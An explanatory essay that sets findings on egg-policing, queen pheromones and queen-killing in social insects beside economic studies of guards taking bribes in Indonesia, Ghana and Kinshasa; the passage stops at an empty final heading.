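The buff-tailed bumblebee, *Bombus terrestris*, may show how worker policing began. Its queen mates only once, so kinship gives workers no reason to destroy each other's eggs on her behalf. Late in the season, workers start laying in large numbers. Zanette, Miller and colleagues (2012), in *Reproductive conflict in bumblebees and the evolution of worker policing*, watched ten colonies at this stage and found that workers laid 69% of the eggs. The bees ate all but about 7% of the workers' eggs and none of those known to be the queen's.

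The queen did 49% of the egg-eating, workers seen laying did 28%, and workers not seen laying did 23%. Some workers not seen laying may still have been able to lay. Zanette and colleagues dissected 105 of them, and 41 had active ovaries. Active ovaries were more common among workers seen eating eggs (17 of 22) than among the others (36 of 96). The other five egg-eaters had inactive ovaries and so were not about to lay, but Zanette and colleagues suggest that they may have been preparing to do so later.

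When Zanette and colleagues incubated the eggs, workers' eggs hatched about as often as the queen's (58% and 61%), so the bees were not clearing out bad eggs. Bumblebees also don't need to empty a cell to use it, because they lay several eggs in a wax cell that stretches as the larvae grow. A bee that eats eggs more likely benefits because her own sons face fewer competitors.

Zanette and colleagues argue from this that worker policing began as selfish policing. In the ancestors of today's social bees, ants and wasps, queens probably mated with one male or very few, so relatedness gave workers no reason to favour the queen's sons over other workers' sons. Workers could still have eaten one another's eggs because they were competing to lay their own. Once queens in some species began mating with many males, even workers that laid no eggs gained by removing other workers' sons, so policing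 no longer depended on the chance to lay. One objection is that some close relatives of this bumblebee mate with several males, so its ancestors may have too. Zanette and colleagues reply that the effective number of mates in those relatives is below two, which is too low for relatedness alone to favour policing.

Zanette and colleagues could not fully explain why bumblebee workers spare the queen's eggs. Wasp workers may spare their queen's eggs because many will become their sisters. But when bumblebee workers lay, almost all of the queen's eggs are male, and the workers are less closely related to those males than to the males in the eggs they destroy. Based on relatedness alone, workers should favour the queen's sons only if she could produce at least 1.5 times as many males as the workers, but the workers were laying more eggs than she was.

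### Police that lay no eggs

In honeybees, the workers that destroy eggs almost never lay any. Their queen mates with many males, so relatedness alone makes policing worthwhile. The ant *Pachycondyla inversa* often has several queens in a colony, which lowers relatedness in a similar way. *Worker policing by egg eating in the ponerine ant Pachycondyla inversa* (D'Ettorre, Heinze and Ratnieks, 2004) reports that when worker-laid eggs were put into colonies with queens, the ants removed 35–62% of them within half an hour.

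Relatedness does not explain every case. Queens of the ant *Camponotus floridanus* mate once, and workers hardly ever lay, but workers still eat worker-laid eggs. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* reports that they do so only in large, established colonies, although relatedness is the same in young ones. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* suggests that the workers may simply be destroying any egg that smells unfamiliar. If so, they are enforcing a rule that workers almost never break, and any benefit they get does not depend on stopping cheats.

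Workers of the ant *Platythyrea punctata* produce daughters without mating, and nestmates are normally clones, equally related to all the young in the nest. A worker therefore gains no genetic advantage by replacing her clonal sister's offspring with her own. Yet Brunner found that workers who policed others were more likely to become egg-layers later, as in *Temnothorax*. Strong or fertile workers may both police more and breed more, so later egg-laying alone doesn't show that they policed in order to breed. The four wasps that laid in the cells they had emptied are better evidence of a private gain, because the eating led directly to egg-laying.

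### The queen's share and the colony's output

Bonckaert and colleagues concluded that selfish policing raises the queen's share of reproduction just as ordinary policing does. Their counts allow a rough check. Laying workers ate 13 workers' eggs and seven of the queen's. During filming, workers refilled seven of the 20 emptied cells and the queen refilled six, so the workers had a net loss of six eggs and the queen a net loss of one. The same calculation for marked workers that laid no eggs gives a net loss of five for the workers and two for the queen. Policing by laying workers therefore helped the queen about as much as policing by non-laying workers, though with so few eggs, a few different outcomes could change the result.

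The benefit to the colony is less certain. Policing prevents waste only if worker reproduction harms the colony, and Hammond and Keller (2004) complained in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* that biologists had largely ignored this harm. Workers that lay eggs do less other work, but the colony does not necessarily raise fewer young as a result. In the buff-tailed bumblebee, an earlier experiment found no sign that laying workers reduced the number of new queens. Giehr and colleagues found balanced numbers of males and young queens in wild *T. crassispinus* colonies, which also suggests little harm. But when they kept colonies in isolation for a year, workers produced a larger share of the males, and males rose to 88% of the sexual offspring.

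Eating an egg wastes part of the resources used to produce it, because the eater recovers only some of them as food. None of these studies compared the number of young queens and males that colonies raised with and without their selfish police. Bonckaert and colleagues also did not compare the survival of eggs laid by police with that of other workers' eggs, so it is unknown whether a policing wasp's own eggs are less likely to be eaten.

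## Queens: control, honest signals and removal by workers

A tree wasp queen eats the male eggs her workers lay, but the workers leave nearly all of her own male eggs alone, so she is almost completely exempt from the rule she enforces. All her offspring are in the colony, so she has a very large stake in it. But she is most closely related to her own sons, and each worker to hers, so they have different interests in who produces the males.

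A queen with a few dozen workers can attack those that lay eggs, and she can eat the eggs. A honeybee queen has tens of thousands of workers and cannot meet them all. Her workers respond instead to her pheromones, chemicals that coat her body. Most workers receive these second-hand, and *Pheromone relay networks in the honeybee* describes how messenger workers spread them through the hive. As long as the pheromones keep arriving, few workers develop active ovaries.

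Biologists disagree about why workers respond to the queen's pheromone. Richard Alexander argued in 1974 that parents can manipulate some of their offspring into helping to raise the others, even when those offspring would do better to breed. On this view, the pheromone is a means of queen control, which suppresses workers' reproduction even though they would gain by resisting. Laurent Keller and Peter Nonacs objected in 1993 that such control would not last, because a worker with a mutation that made her immune would have more sons and the mutation would spread. They thought the pheromone was more likely to be an honest signal that workers benefit from obeying. A worker who detects a fertile queen may gain more by raising sisters than by laying eggs, especially if her nestmates would eat the eggs anyway.

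### When suppression pays the queen

Olejarz, Veller and Nowak (2017), in *The evolution of queen control over worker reproduction in the social Hymenoptera*, worked out when each view would be right. (Hymenoptera are the insect order that includes ants, bees and wasps.) In their model, each colony has one queen, and her workers can lay male eggs but cannot mate. A mutation then arises that makes queens suppress their workers' sons. Four quantities decide whether it succeeds:

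- p is the share of the colony's males that the queen produces without suppression.
- p′ is her share with suppression.
- r is the colony's output of young queens and males without suppression.
- r′ is its output with suppression.

A rare suppression mutation spreads if

r′/r > 1 − (p′ − p)/(2 + p + p′)

Once every queen carries it, queens that don't suppress cannot return if

r′/r > 1 − (p′ − p)/(2(1 + p′))

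Both conditions follow from counting the queen's genes in the colony's young queens and males. The queen supplies half of a daughter's genes, all of a son's and, on average, half of a worker's son's. If she lays a share p of the males, she therefore supplies (1 + p)/2 of the males' genes. Queens also supply half the genes of the next generation's females and (1 + p)/2 of its males' genes, which over many generations makes the young queens, as a group, worth 1 + p times as much as the young males.

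On this scale, a queen who does not suppress scores r × [(1 + p)/2 + (1 + p)/2], or r(1 + p). The first term in the brackets is for her daughters and the second is for the males. A rare queen who suppresses scores r′ × [(1 + p)/2 + (1 + p′)/2]. Suppression spreads when the suppressing queen's score is higher, and rearranging that inequality gives the first condition. The second condition comes from the same comparison in a population where all the other queens suppress.

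Suppose a queen produces half of the males without suppression and all of them with it, and the colony's output is r without suppression and r′ with it. A rare suppressing queen scores 1.75r′ and the others score 1.5r, so suppression spreads if r′/r exceeds 6/7. Once all queens suppress, each scores 2r′ and a queen who stops suppressing scores 1.75r, so suppression is secure if r′/r exceeds 7/8. Suppression can therefore spread even if it reduces the colony's output by up to a seventh. If the loss is between an eighth and a seventh, both kinds of queen persist. The number of males a queen has mated with does not affect either threshold, because it does not change how much of the young's genetic material comes from her.

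A queen's entire reproductive success depends on her colony, yet she can gain from suppression that makes the colony less productive, because it gives her a larger share of what the colony still produces. Her stake in the colony limits the damage, since she would lose if suppression reduced the colony's output by more than a seventh.

### When workers would gain by resisting

Olejarz and colleagues then supposed that a second mutation made workers immune to the queen's chemical, so that they began to lay again. The suppression is coercive if this mutation would spread, because workers then gain by resisting, but the chemical is an honest signal if the mutation would die out. They took the conditions for this test from an earlier model, *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics*. In the simplest version, the colony's output and the queen's share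 of the males change in proportion to the number of workers that stop laying.

The table gives the outcomes for a queen who has mated once and whose share of the males rises from half to all.

| Output with suppression, relative to output without it | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 0.86 | Suppression does not spread |
| 0.86 to 0.875 | Suppressing and non-suppressing queens coexist |
| 0.875 to about 1.13 | All queens suppress, but immune workers can then spread (coercion) |
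| Above about 1.14 | All queens suppress, and immune workers cannot spread (honest signal) |

The small gap between the last two rows depends on whether a worker needs one or two copies of the mutation to be immune. Even suppression that raises the colony's output by 10% is coercive by this test, because a worker who obeys gives up her own sons and the extra output does not make up for that loss.

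If the queen has mated with two males instead of one, the colony's output must rise by 19–21% before workers do better by obeying her than by laying eggs. Workers are then less closely related, on average, to the extra young queens the colony raises, so they gain less from them. Multiple mating therefore gives workers more reason to eat one another's eggs but less reason to stop laying their own.

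Most mutations probably change a colony's output only slightly, which puts them in the coercive range. Olejarz and colleagues therefore expect that social insects went through repeated arms races, in which queens gained control, workers escaped it, and queens evolved new means of suppression.

Workers may not always be able to escape the queen's control, though. A single mutation might not make a worker immune to a blend of many chemicals, and it would not protect her from a queen who bites her or eats her eggs. If workers cannot evolve immunity, strong control can lead them to stop laying altogether. When a once-mated queen produces half of the males, a mutation that makes workers completely sterile has to raise colony output by about 15% to spread. When she produces 90% of them, a rise of less than 3% is enough, because sterile workers give up fewer sons. Strong policing by other workers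 should have much the same effect.

Coercion can also turn into agreement. Workers that no longer lay can evolve to be better at other work, and the colony's output may rise until selection no longer favours workers that are immune to the queen's chemical. *Eusociality through conflict dissolution* describes another route, in which mothers who receive help evolve to produce more offspring. This makes help more valuable, until helping is in the helpers' own interest even without coercion. A queen's chemical could therefore have begun as a means of control and be an honest signal today.

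Whether manipulation by mothers also produced the first workers is a separate dispute. Rees-Baylis and colleagues proposed a model in which mothers underfeed some offspring, and these small offspring do better to stay and help than to leave. But da Silva points out in *Eusocial workers must evolve before maternal control* (2024) that undersized offspring would leave and breed badly unless helping had already evolved. Boomsma adds in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera* (2025) that the model allows queens to have several mates, whereas the ancestors of today's social bees, wasps and ants mated once. Neither objection affects the model of Olejarz and colleagues, which starts with colonies that already have workers.

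Biologists could in principle measure all four quantities in that model, but experiments on queen pheromones have mostly measured other things. The limited evidence on output points towards coercion. The experiment on laying bumblebee workers found no sign that they reduced the number of new queens, which suggests that r′/r is close to 1 in that species. If so, its workers would gain by resisting suppression, and late in the season they do lay in large numbers.

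### Testing queens on other species' workers

If queens keep changing their pheromones in an arms race with resistant workers, the pheromones should differ greatly between species and have little effect on another species' workers. Honest signals should change more slowly and work across species.

In *Queen pheromones in Temnothorax ants*, Brunner, Kroiss and colleagues (2011) tested this by exchanging worker pupae among colonies of four species, so that workers grew up under a foreign queen. Workers with a queen of their own species never developed active ovaries, while some workers in every queenless colony did. The mixed colonies fell in between. Where *T. unifasciatus* workers lived with *T. nylanderi* queens, 165 of the 191 males were the workers' sons. In the reverse combination, the *T. nylanderi* workers seemed to respond to the foreign queen and produced no males.

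This result partly supports both hypotheses. Queens had less effect on other species' workers, as would be expected from an arms race, but they still had some effect. The evidence from the waxy hydrocarbons on the ants' bodies was also ambiguous. In four of six comparisons between species, the queens' hydrocarbons differed slightly more than the workers' did. Queens' scents might also diverge for an unrelated reason, such as helping males find mates of their own species.

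A wider comparison across insects favours the view that queen pheromones are honest signals. Hydrocarbons act as queen pheromones in ants, wasps and bumblebees, and in many solitary insects they also change with a female's fertility. Queen pheromones may therefore have evolved from by-products of fertility that other insects could already detect, rather than as a way to control workers chemically. Honeybee queens are harder to explain this way because they use many substances from several glands, which might be the result of a long arms race between queens and workers.

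### A hormone that ties the signal to fertility

An honest signal needs something that stops infertile or low-ranking insects from faking it. In the common wasp, juvenile hormone may do this. Oliveira, Vollet-Neto and colleagues (2017), in *Hormonal pleiotropy helps maintain queen signal honesty in a highly eusocial wasp*, found 325 times as much juvenile hormone in the blood of egg-laying queens as in workers, and 88 times as much as in young, unmated queens. They then treated newly emerged workers with a synthetic version. After 13 days, the workers' surface chemicals were midway between those of normal workers and queens. Treated workers with developed ovaries produced more of all four compounds that common wasp queens are known to use to suppress laying.

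The hormone also affects the marks workers use to recognise eggs. In *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* (2020), Oi, Brown and colleagues gave it to common wasp workers, which then laid an estimated 12 times as many eggs in a week as untreated workers. Their eggs smelled more like the queen's, and their nestmates ate a smaller share of them. In the paper's fitted model, about 11% of these eggs disappeared within a day, compared with 28% of the eggs of untreated workers.

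Workers could therefore escape policing if they had enough of the hormone. Oi and colleagues suggest that in nature the hormone would also make such a worker's body smell fertile, which would expose her and might lead her nestmates to attack her. They are less sure why evolution has not separated the two effects, since a worker who could mark her eggs without changing her own scent would benefit greatly.

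These experiments show that the signal is reliable, but to be honest in Keller and Nonacs's sense, it must also benefit the workers who respond to it. A chemical can accurately reveal that a queen is fertile even if workers would have more descendants by ignoring it. Oliveira and Oi's teams did not test whether workers gain by obeying. In the common wasp they probably do, because other workers destroy almost all worker-laid eggs when a queen is present. That makes obedience partly a response to policing by other workers, which benefits the queen without her having to do it.

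### Newer findings from honeybees and mole-rats

Honeybee workers can replace a queen by raising a new one, so they need to know how well the current one is doing. McAfee, Alcazar Magaña and colleagues tested whether workers judge a queen by the size of her ovaries in *Differences in honeybee queen pheromones revealed by LC-MS/MS* (2024). They put 150 queens into colonies that had lost theirs. Some had spent 18 days in small cages where they could not lay, and their ovaries had shrunk by about a quarter. Workers accepted these queens at least as readily as the others. By the end of the summer, 90% of them were still in place, compared with 76% of the younger queens that had never been caged, although the difference could be due to chance.

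McAfee and colleagues concluded that workers do not judge queens by ovary size. However, a queen's ovaries shrink and regrow with her circumstances, so a caged queen's ovaries may have regrown before the workers decided.

*Elevated virus infection of honey bee queens reduces methyl oleate production* (2025) found a stronger link. Virus-infected queens produced less methyl oleate, one component of the queen's pheromone, and workers began raising replacements in response. Restricting the ovaries of uninfected queens also reduced methyl oleate. McAfee and colleagues had found no difference in methyl oleate between their groups, so the two studies' results conflict on how closely it tracks the condition of the ovaries. The studies also tested different decisions, and workers may rely on different cues when choosing whether to accept an unfamiliar queen than when deciding whether to keep their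 own.

An experiment on naked mole-rats showed that a queen's chemical signal can keep other females from taking over even when no queen is present. These African rodents live in colonies in which one female breeds and the others stay infertile. In *A queen odour mediates reproductive suppression in a eusocial mammal*, Khallaf, Hart and colleagues (2026) compared the odours of 351 animals and found that queens carry large amounts of isopropyl myristate, which non-breeding animals almost entirely lack. Its level peaks when the queen ovulates. Exposure to it changed the hormones of non-breeding females in ways that suppress reproduction. No female took over while the researchers added it every day to a colony without a queen, but fighting and competition to breed began when they stopped.

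This result comes from a single colony. In nature, the odour is a good indication that a fertile queen is present, and subordinates may gain by responding to it. In the laboratory, the animals had no effective way to check whether there was such a queen, so the same response to the chemical kept them from breeding even though no queen benefited.

In many insect species, workers produce some males while the queen is alive. *Origin, behaviour, and genetics of reproductive workers in an invasive ant* cites a survey that found this in 69 of 90 species whose workers have working ovaries. In the tropical bumblebee *Bombus wilmattae*, workers produced about 85% of the males, according to *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae*, although at least four of the five colonies studied still had a queen. Neither queen control nor an honest signal, then, keeps workers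 sterile in every species.

### Workers that kill their queen

Workers that cannot escape suppression can kill the queen. Kevin Loope studied this in *Dolichovespula arenaria*, a North American yellowjacket in the same genus as the tree wasp and the Norwegian wasp. He filmed 18 laboratory colonies continuously and saw workers kill the queen in three. Of 31 mature colonies he collected from the wild, 13 showed signs of queen killing, such as having no queen, according to Live Science's *Revolt in the Hive*. He then analysed the genes of workers from 21 of the wild colonies.

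Loope reported in *Queen killing is linked to high worker-worker relatedness in a social wasp* (2015) that queens had died mainly in colonies where most workers were full sisters. This fits the relatedness figures. Among full sisters, a worker whose queen dies helps raise nephews instead of less closely related brothers, and she may also have sons of her own. Among half-sisters, a worker gains much less from the queen's death, so a queen who mates with several males is safer from her workers.

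Loope inferred most of the killings from missing queens, and queens also die of other causes. Perhaps queens that mate twice are healthier, but health would not easily explain why the pattern also appeared among them. Twice-mated queens that used mostly one male's sperm, so that most of their workers were full sisters, were more likely to have died. Loope doesn't know how workers could judge their relatedness, though he suggests that a colony with two fathers may have a greater variety of scents.

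Timing helps to explain why wasp workers lose little by killing their queen. Yellowjacket colonies last for a single season and produce males near its end. By then the queen has already laid the eggs that became the workforce, and the colony will soon die whether or not she lives. Her value to the workers therefore falls as the season goes on.

Queen killing is more puzzling in the ant *Temnothorax crassispinus*, because its colonies last for years and cannot raise more workers without a queen. For *Queen execution in a monogynous ant* (2021), Giehr and Heinze kept wild-collected colonies outdoors in artificial nests. Of the 320 colonies with a queen, 119 killed her or drove her out within six weeks. Workers bit queens' legs, cut off their limbs or heads, and threatened those that tried to return.

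Four weeks after expelling its queen, the typical colony had kept 69% of its larvae, compared with 91% in colonies that still had a queen. But the following year, it produced about 94 males, twice as many as a colony with a queen. Half of the colonies that had expelled their queens were still alive three years later, about the same proportion as the others.

Giehr and Heinze found no sign that workers single out queens that are sick, infertile or unrelated to them, as they should if killing were a check on bad queens. The attacks came in early spring, as queens were starting to lay again. In an earlier study, workers groomed diseased queens and did not attack them. Genetic tests on 27 of the attacked queens suggested that 11 were the mothers of most of the workers, while 12 seemed to be unrelated to them. Queens that were not the workers' mothers were not clearly more common among those attacked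 than in undisturbed colonies.

Collecting the colonies may have provoked some of the violence. Giehr and Heinze doubt that this explains all of it, because the attacks began weeks after the move, and two of 22 colonies they watched four years later also contained freshly mutilated queens. They could not rule out that warmer winters and drier summers had weakened the queens.

Workers in both species can remove an enforcer, but they do so when they would gain from her absence, whether or not she has harmed the colony. A productive queen whose workers are closely related to each other can be in more danger than an unproductive one whose workers are half-sisters.

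Honeybees come closer to checking a queen's performance, since workers raise a new queen when the old one is failing. But replacing a queen is dangerous. McAfee and colleagues cite evidence that colonies that have lost or replaced their queen are more than three times as likely to die in the next 50 days. Workers therefore have reason to tolerate a mediocre queen, and they benefit greatly from an accurate signal of her condition.

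### False queens in honeybee colonies

An insect that can imitate that signal can take the queen's place. Workers of the Cape honeybee, a South African subspecies, can produce daughters without mating, and one lineage has become parasitic. Its workers enter colonies of a neighbouring subspecies, develop active ovaries and produce queen pheromones. The resident workers treat them as queens. The true queen and these false queens then compete chemically, and the true queen usually dies. The invaders take over the egg-laying, and the colony eventually collapses.

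The invaders survive the collapse of a colony they have ruined because some of them move to other colonies. They have a much smaller stake in any one colony than its own queen does, so they have less reason to keep it productive.

The hormone link in common wasps may explain why this kind of false signal is rare among them. Oi and colleagues suggest that signals are harder to fake where one hormone governs both the signal and fertility. In honeybees, juvenile hormone no longer controls reproduction, and egg-laying queens have very little of it. Cape workers do become fertile, so their signal is accurate in that respect, but they falsely signal that they are the colony's queen and the mother of its workers.

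A living queen can resist parasitic workers. Mumoki, Pirk and colleagues (2018), in *Reproductive parasitism by worker honey bees suppressed by queens*, collected 64 of these workers from infested colonies in the field. All 36 from queenless colonies had active ovaries, but only three of the 28 from colonies with a queen did. The workers from queenless colonies also produced an almost entirely queen-like pheromone, while most of those living with a queen still smelled like workers.

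Mumoki and colleagues conclude that the host queen suppresses the invaders as a Cape queen would, but their data also fit the opposite sequence. They did not assign the invaders to colonies at random, so some queenless colonies may have lost their queens because the invaders there had already become fertile. Their results still suggest that a queen who keeps rivals sterile can protect her workers as well as herself. Resident workers that could ignore queen pheromones would be harder for both the invaders and the queen to control.

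### Ant queens that turn workers against their mother

Some ant queens take over a colony without having to imitate its queen for long. A newly mated queen of *Lasius orientalis* or *Lasius umbratus* has no workers, so she invades another species' nest and uses its workers to raise her young. To do so, she must get rid of the resident queen. Taku Shimada, Yuji Tanaka and Keizo Takasuka (2025) showed in *Socially parasitic ant queens chemically induce queen-matricide in host workers* that the invader gets the workers to kill their own queen.

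Shimada and Tanaka, both amateur ant keepers, made the observations in captive colonies. Kyushu University's *Parasitic matricide, ants chemically compel host workers to kill their own queen* (2025) reports that the researchers first housed each invading queen overnight with a few host workers and cocoons, because resident workers would attack a stranger. She picked up the colony's scent, and they let her through. She then approached the resident queen and sprayed her with abdominal fluid.

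An *L. orientalis* queen sprayed the host queen about 15 times in 20 hours. The workers grew increasingly aggressive towards their mother and after four days had killed her. Science News' *This parasitic ant tricks workers into committing matricide* reports that an *L. umbratus* queen needed only two sprays, and the workers killed their queen within half a day. In both cases, the workers then accepted the invader, who began to lay eggs.

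The researchers suspect that the fluid is formic acid. Many ants spray it at enemies, and nestmates treat its smell as a sign of danger. Since the invader and her hosts belong to the same genus, the hosts would recognise it. Workers may attack their mother because she suddenly smells like a threat to the colony. Nobody has confirmed this. Takasuka told Science News that tests with synthetic formic acid could show whether it triggers the attack by itself or whether another chemical is involved.

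The wasp workers Loope studied gained from killing their queen, but these ants do not. They lose their only source of sisters and then care for another species' young. They attack their queen as if defending the colony, so the invader only has to change which ant they treat as the enemy. Being fertile or productive does not protect the resident queen, because the workers are reacting to the spray.

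*L. orientalis* and *L. umbratus* became parasites independently, so the trick has probably evolved at least twice. In *Lasius reginae*, a close relative of *L. umbratus*, however, the invading queen throttles the resident queen herself, as Takasuka notes in Myrmecological News Blog's *Ant keepers contribute to the science of colony foundation by parasitic Lasius* (2026). Leaving the killing to the workers may spare an invader from injury, but Christine Johnson, an ant biologist who was not involved in the study, told Science News that workers may accept a new queen and still refuse to raise her young.

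## Guards who take bribes: pay, penalties and field evidence

A police officer has less at stake in the society he polices than a queen has in her colony, which contains all her offspring. He bears only a tiny part of the harm his bribe-taking causes, and he can usually find another job. Employers try to give him a stake in keeping his job by paying him well and threatening to dismiss him if he takes bribes.

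Two kinds of bribe damage a rule in different ways. In a collusive bribe, an offender pays the guard to overlook an offence, while in extortion the guard makes an innocent person pay. Verma and Sengupta (2015), in *Bribe and Punishment*, use the economist Kaushik Basu's term "harassment bribes" for payments that officials demand for services people are already entitled to.

Suppose the fine for overloading a truck is 100, but guards settle for a bribe of 60. Overloading still costs the driver 60, so the rule deters some overloading, though less than the full fine would. If the guards also demand 60 from drivers with legal loads, a driver saves nothing by obeying, so the rule deters nobody, however much the guards collect.

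Truck drivers in Indonesia paid bribes whether or not they had broken a rule. For *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, Olken and Barron (2009) sent surveyors on 304 truck journeys to and from the province of Aceh, where they saw drivers make more than 6,000 illegal payments. At weigh stations, drivers paid about $0.36 more for each extra ton they were overweight, which gave them a slight reason to carry less, but two-thirds of the trucks within the limit paid too. At roadside checkpoints, police and soldiers mentioned a specific violation in only 21 of 5,387 payments.

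### The wage that keeps a guard honest

The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler argued in 1974 that a guard weighs a bribe against the income he would lose if caught. A simple version of their argument needs four quantities:

- w is the guard's wage.
- v is what he could earn in another job.
- b is the bribe.
- d is the chance that his employer catches him, in which case he loses both the job and the bribe.

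An honest guard earns w. A guard who takes the bribe earns w + b if he gets away with it and v if he doesn't, so he stays honest if

w ≥ (1 − d)(w + b) + dv

Subtracting (1 − d)w from both sides and dividing by d gives

w − v ≥ b(1 − d)/d

If the bribe is 100 and the chance of detection is 0.2, the employer must pay the guard 100 × 0.8/0.2 = 400 more than he could earn elsewhere to stop him taking it. If the chance of detection were 0.5, a premium of 100 would be enough, but at 0.05 it would have to be 1,900. Higher pay therefore deters bribery only when there is a real risk of dismissal.

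The premium may have to be higher if the person who catches the guard also takes bribes. With a premium of 400, a guard who is reported loses 500, counting the bribe, so he would pay up to 500 for silence. If the detector demands all of it, the guard expects to lose 0.2 × 500 = 100, and the premium still just deters him. But if the detector settles for half, or 250, the guard expects to lose only 50 and takes the bribe. The premium would have to rise to 900 to deter him. In general, if the detector can extract a share s of what the guard stands to lose, the condition is the same as before with ds in place of d.

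A detector who takes bribes at a fixed price is worse still. If the detector always settles for 50, a guard who takes a bribe of 100 expects to pay only 10, and no wage will keep the guard honest.

### Ghana doubles its police pay

In July 2010, Ghana doubled the salaries of its police officers, partly to reduce bribery on the roads. Customs officers got no such rise. In *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?*, Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang compared the two groups on the road from the Ghanaian port of Tema to Ouagadougou in Burkina Faso. Between 2006 and 2012, the drivers of 2,147 trucks wrote down how long officials held them at each stop and how much they paid. An expert had checked the trucks' papers before departure, so officials had little legitimate reason to demand money.

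Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang measured how police behaviour changed after the pay rise and subtracted the change among customs officers over the same period.

| Outcome in Ghana | Change among police, relative to customs officers |
|---|---|
| Time spent seeking a bribe | 1.6 minutes more per stop (19%) |
| Average payment | About $0.25 more per stop (25–27%) |
| Number of stops | 0.7 more per trip (8%) |
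| Number of bribes paid | No clear change |

Police let more trucks pass without paying (19%, up from 10%), but they stopped trucks more often, so drivers still paid about as many bribes per trip.

The size of the increase in police bribes is uncertain. Customs officers took smaller bribes after July 2010, which accounts for some of the gap between the two groups. Police bribes had also been growing relative to customs bribes since 2008, although the two moved together in the year before the pay rise. Adding officials in Burkina Faso, who dealt with the same trucks, to the comparison gave an estimated increase in payments of about a third.

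Drivers' own records may also be unreliable. In Aceh, drivers interviewed after their trips reported more than twice as much in bribes as surveyors had seen on similar trips. The Ghanaian drivers wrote down each payment on the road, which should make their records more accurate. Exaggeration would distort the comparison only if drivers exaggerated police bribes more after the pay rise, perhaps out of resentment. Even so, nothing in the data suggests that doubling police pay reduced bribery.

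Ghana did not step up enforcement when it raised police pay. If officers ran little risk of dismissal, the wage condition predicts that they would carry on as before, but it does not explain why they would demand more. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang think the rise changed the income officers felt they should have. They credit the idea to Kofi, a taxi driver in Accra, who told them that the rise had made policemen "more important" people who needed an income to match. This explanation fits the results, but they did not directly measure what officers expected to earn.

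Studies elsewhere disagree about whether higher pay reduces corruption. *Money matters* describes the link between public officials' pay and corruption in earlier studies as surprisingly weak. But Le, de Haan and Dietzenbacher, in *Do Higher Government Wages Reduce Corruption?*, used pay data from national household and labour surveys and found that higher government wages were associated with much less corruption at relatively low income levels. Such comparisons can't easily separate the effect of pay from that of supervision, because a government that pays its officials well may also watch them more closely.

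### Fewer checkpoints, bigger bribes

Governments can also reduce bribery by removing some of the guards. Indonesia withdrew 31,690 of the 55,480 soldiers and police stationed in Aceh after a peace agreement ended a 30-year civil war there in August 2005, though its aim was not to reduce bribery. On the road from the Acehnese town of Meulaboh to Medan, the average number of checkpoints within Aceh fell from about 31 to 2.5 during Olken and Barron's study. The rest of the road runs through North Sumatra province, which kept its dozen or so checkpoints.

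Officials at checkpoints in North Sumatra then raised the average bribe they charged by roughly 5–8% for every 10% fall in the number of checkpoints on the whole route.

This is how independent sellers would behave if a customer had to buy from all of them. Suppose that every truck would travel if there were no bribes, half would if bribes came to $50 per trip, and none would if they came to $100. A single official would make the most by charging $50. Three independent officials would each charge $25, or $75 in total, because each ignores the bribes that the other two lose when his own demand keeps trucks off the road. If two of them leave, the third doubles his bribe to $50, so drivers save only $25 of the $50 that the other two used to take.

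Most of Olken and Barron's estimates are consistent with the remaining officials recovering part of what the others used to collect. Some estimates are too imprecise to rule out that these officials recovered all of it.

Publicity may have reduced the number of checkpoints further. Olken and Barron released their first results in April 2006, and the provincial newspaper made them its lead story for four days. About two weeks later, the number of checkpoints in Aceh fell by more than a quarter, and police raided one that was collecting bribes. The estimated effect varies with the statistical method, but the raid suggests that public exposure made senior officers act on bribery they had long tolerated.

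### Quotas in Kinshasa's traffic police

In the pricing example, a boss who set all the bribes would charge drivers less in total than three independent officials would. But a boss can also organise extortion that his subordinates could not carry out alone. Sánchez de la Sierra, Titeca and colleagues (2022), in *The Real State*, studied such a system in the traffic police of Kinshasa, Democratic Republic of Congo. They spent three years building trust with people in and around the agency, and in 2015 worked with 160 of them to record what happened in the street and inside police stations.

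Each day, station commanders gave teams of street officers a quota of 4 to 16 drivers to bring in. In return for meeting the quota, the street officers could collect small tolls for themselves. At the station, judicial officers with the power to bring charges bargained with the drivers, who paid an average bribe of $20 or an average fine of $46. An average station took about $12,100 a month in bribes, nearly two-thirds of it inside the station, and about $3,000 in fines. Sánchez de la Sierra and colleagues reported in 2024 that the agency's revenue, including bribes, was five times what it collected in fines.

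To find out how the quotas affected traffic, the researchers persuaded commanders to halve the quotas for certain teams on randomly chosen days, and paid the commanders for the income they lost. Observers at 18 intersections noted every hour whether there had been an accident or a traffic jam. Intersections averaged 0.84 hours with an accident on normal days and 0.30 on days when the researchers had asked for a lower quota. Officers also spent about a quarter less time away from their posts escorting drivers to the station on those days.

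Sánchez de la Sierra and colleagues calculated from these results that the quotas caused almost all the accidents at the intersections and 65% of the traffic jams. The evidence that quotas cause accidents is strong, but the researchers reached these totals by assuming that each driver removed from the quota has the same effect, down to a quota of zero. On that assumption, abolishing the average quota of 6.5 drivers would prevent about 1.5 accident hours a day, more than there were to begin with. The evidence on jams is weaker, because average hours with a jam fell only from 1.46 to 1.37. In a later summary for a general audience, allAfrica's *Kinshasa's Traffic Cops Run an Extortion Scheme* (2025), the researchers lower the share of jams to 40% and call it suggestive.

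The quotas also led officers to extort drivers. Raising a quota led officers to make more accusations that nobody else could check, such as dangerous driving, but had no clear effect on accusations that others could verify, such as driving without a licence. According to the 2025 summary, third parties could not verify 82% of all accusations. The additional drivers whom officers brought in were mostly taxi drivers and others with no powerful protector to call, and being friends with a senior official kept drivers out of the station more reliably than obeying the traffic code did.

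When commanders asked street officers for fewer drivers, the officers did not make up the difference by taking more bribes, so the total collected in bribes fell. The commanders' demands therefore caused much of the extortion. Paying stations to lower their quotas would also be cheap. Each driver in the quota was worth about $8 to a station, so about $37 would compensate it for a cut large enough to prevent one hour with an accident, probably far less than the accident would cost the drivers involved. But such payments might not work for long, because if commanders came to expect a higher income, as Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang think Ghana's police did, they could take the compensation and raise the quotas again.

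The researchers also suggest letting station officials keep a large share of the fines for genuine offences, so that they gain by pursuing real offenders. This could backfire while officials can still invent offences. The researchers also want limits on the power to bring charges, and they warn that quotas tied to fines could make congestion worse.

### When superiors want a share

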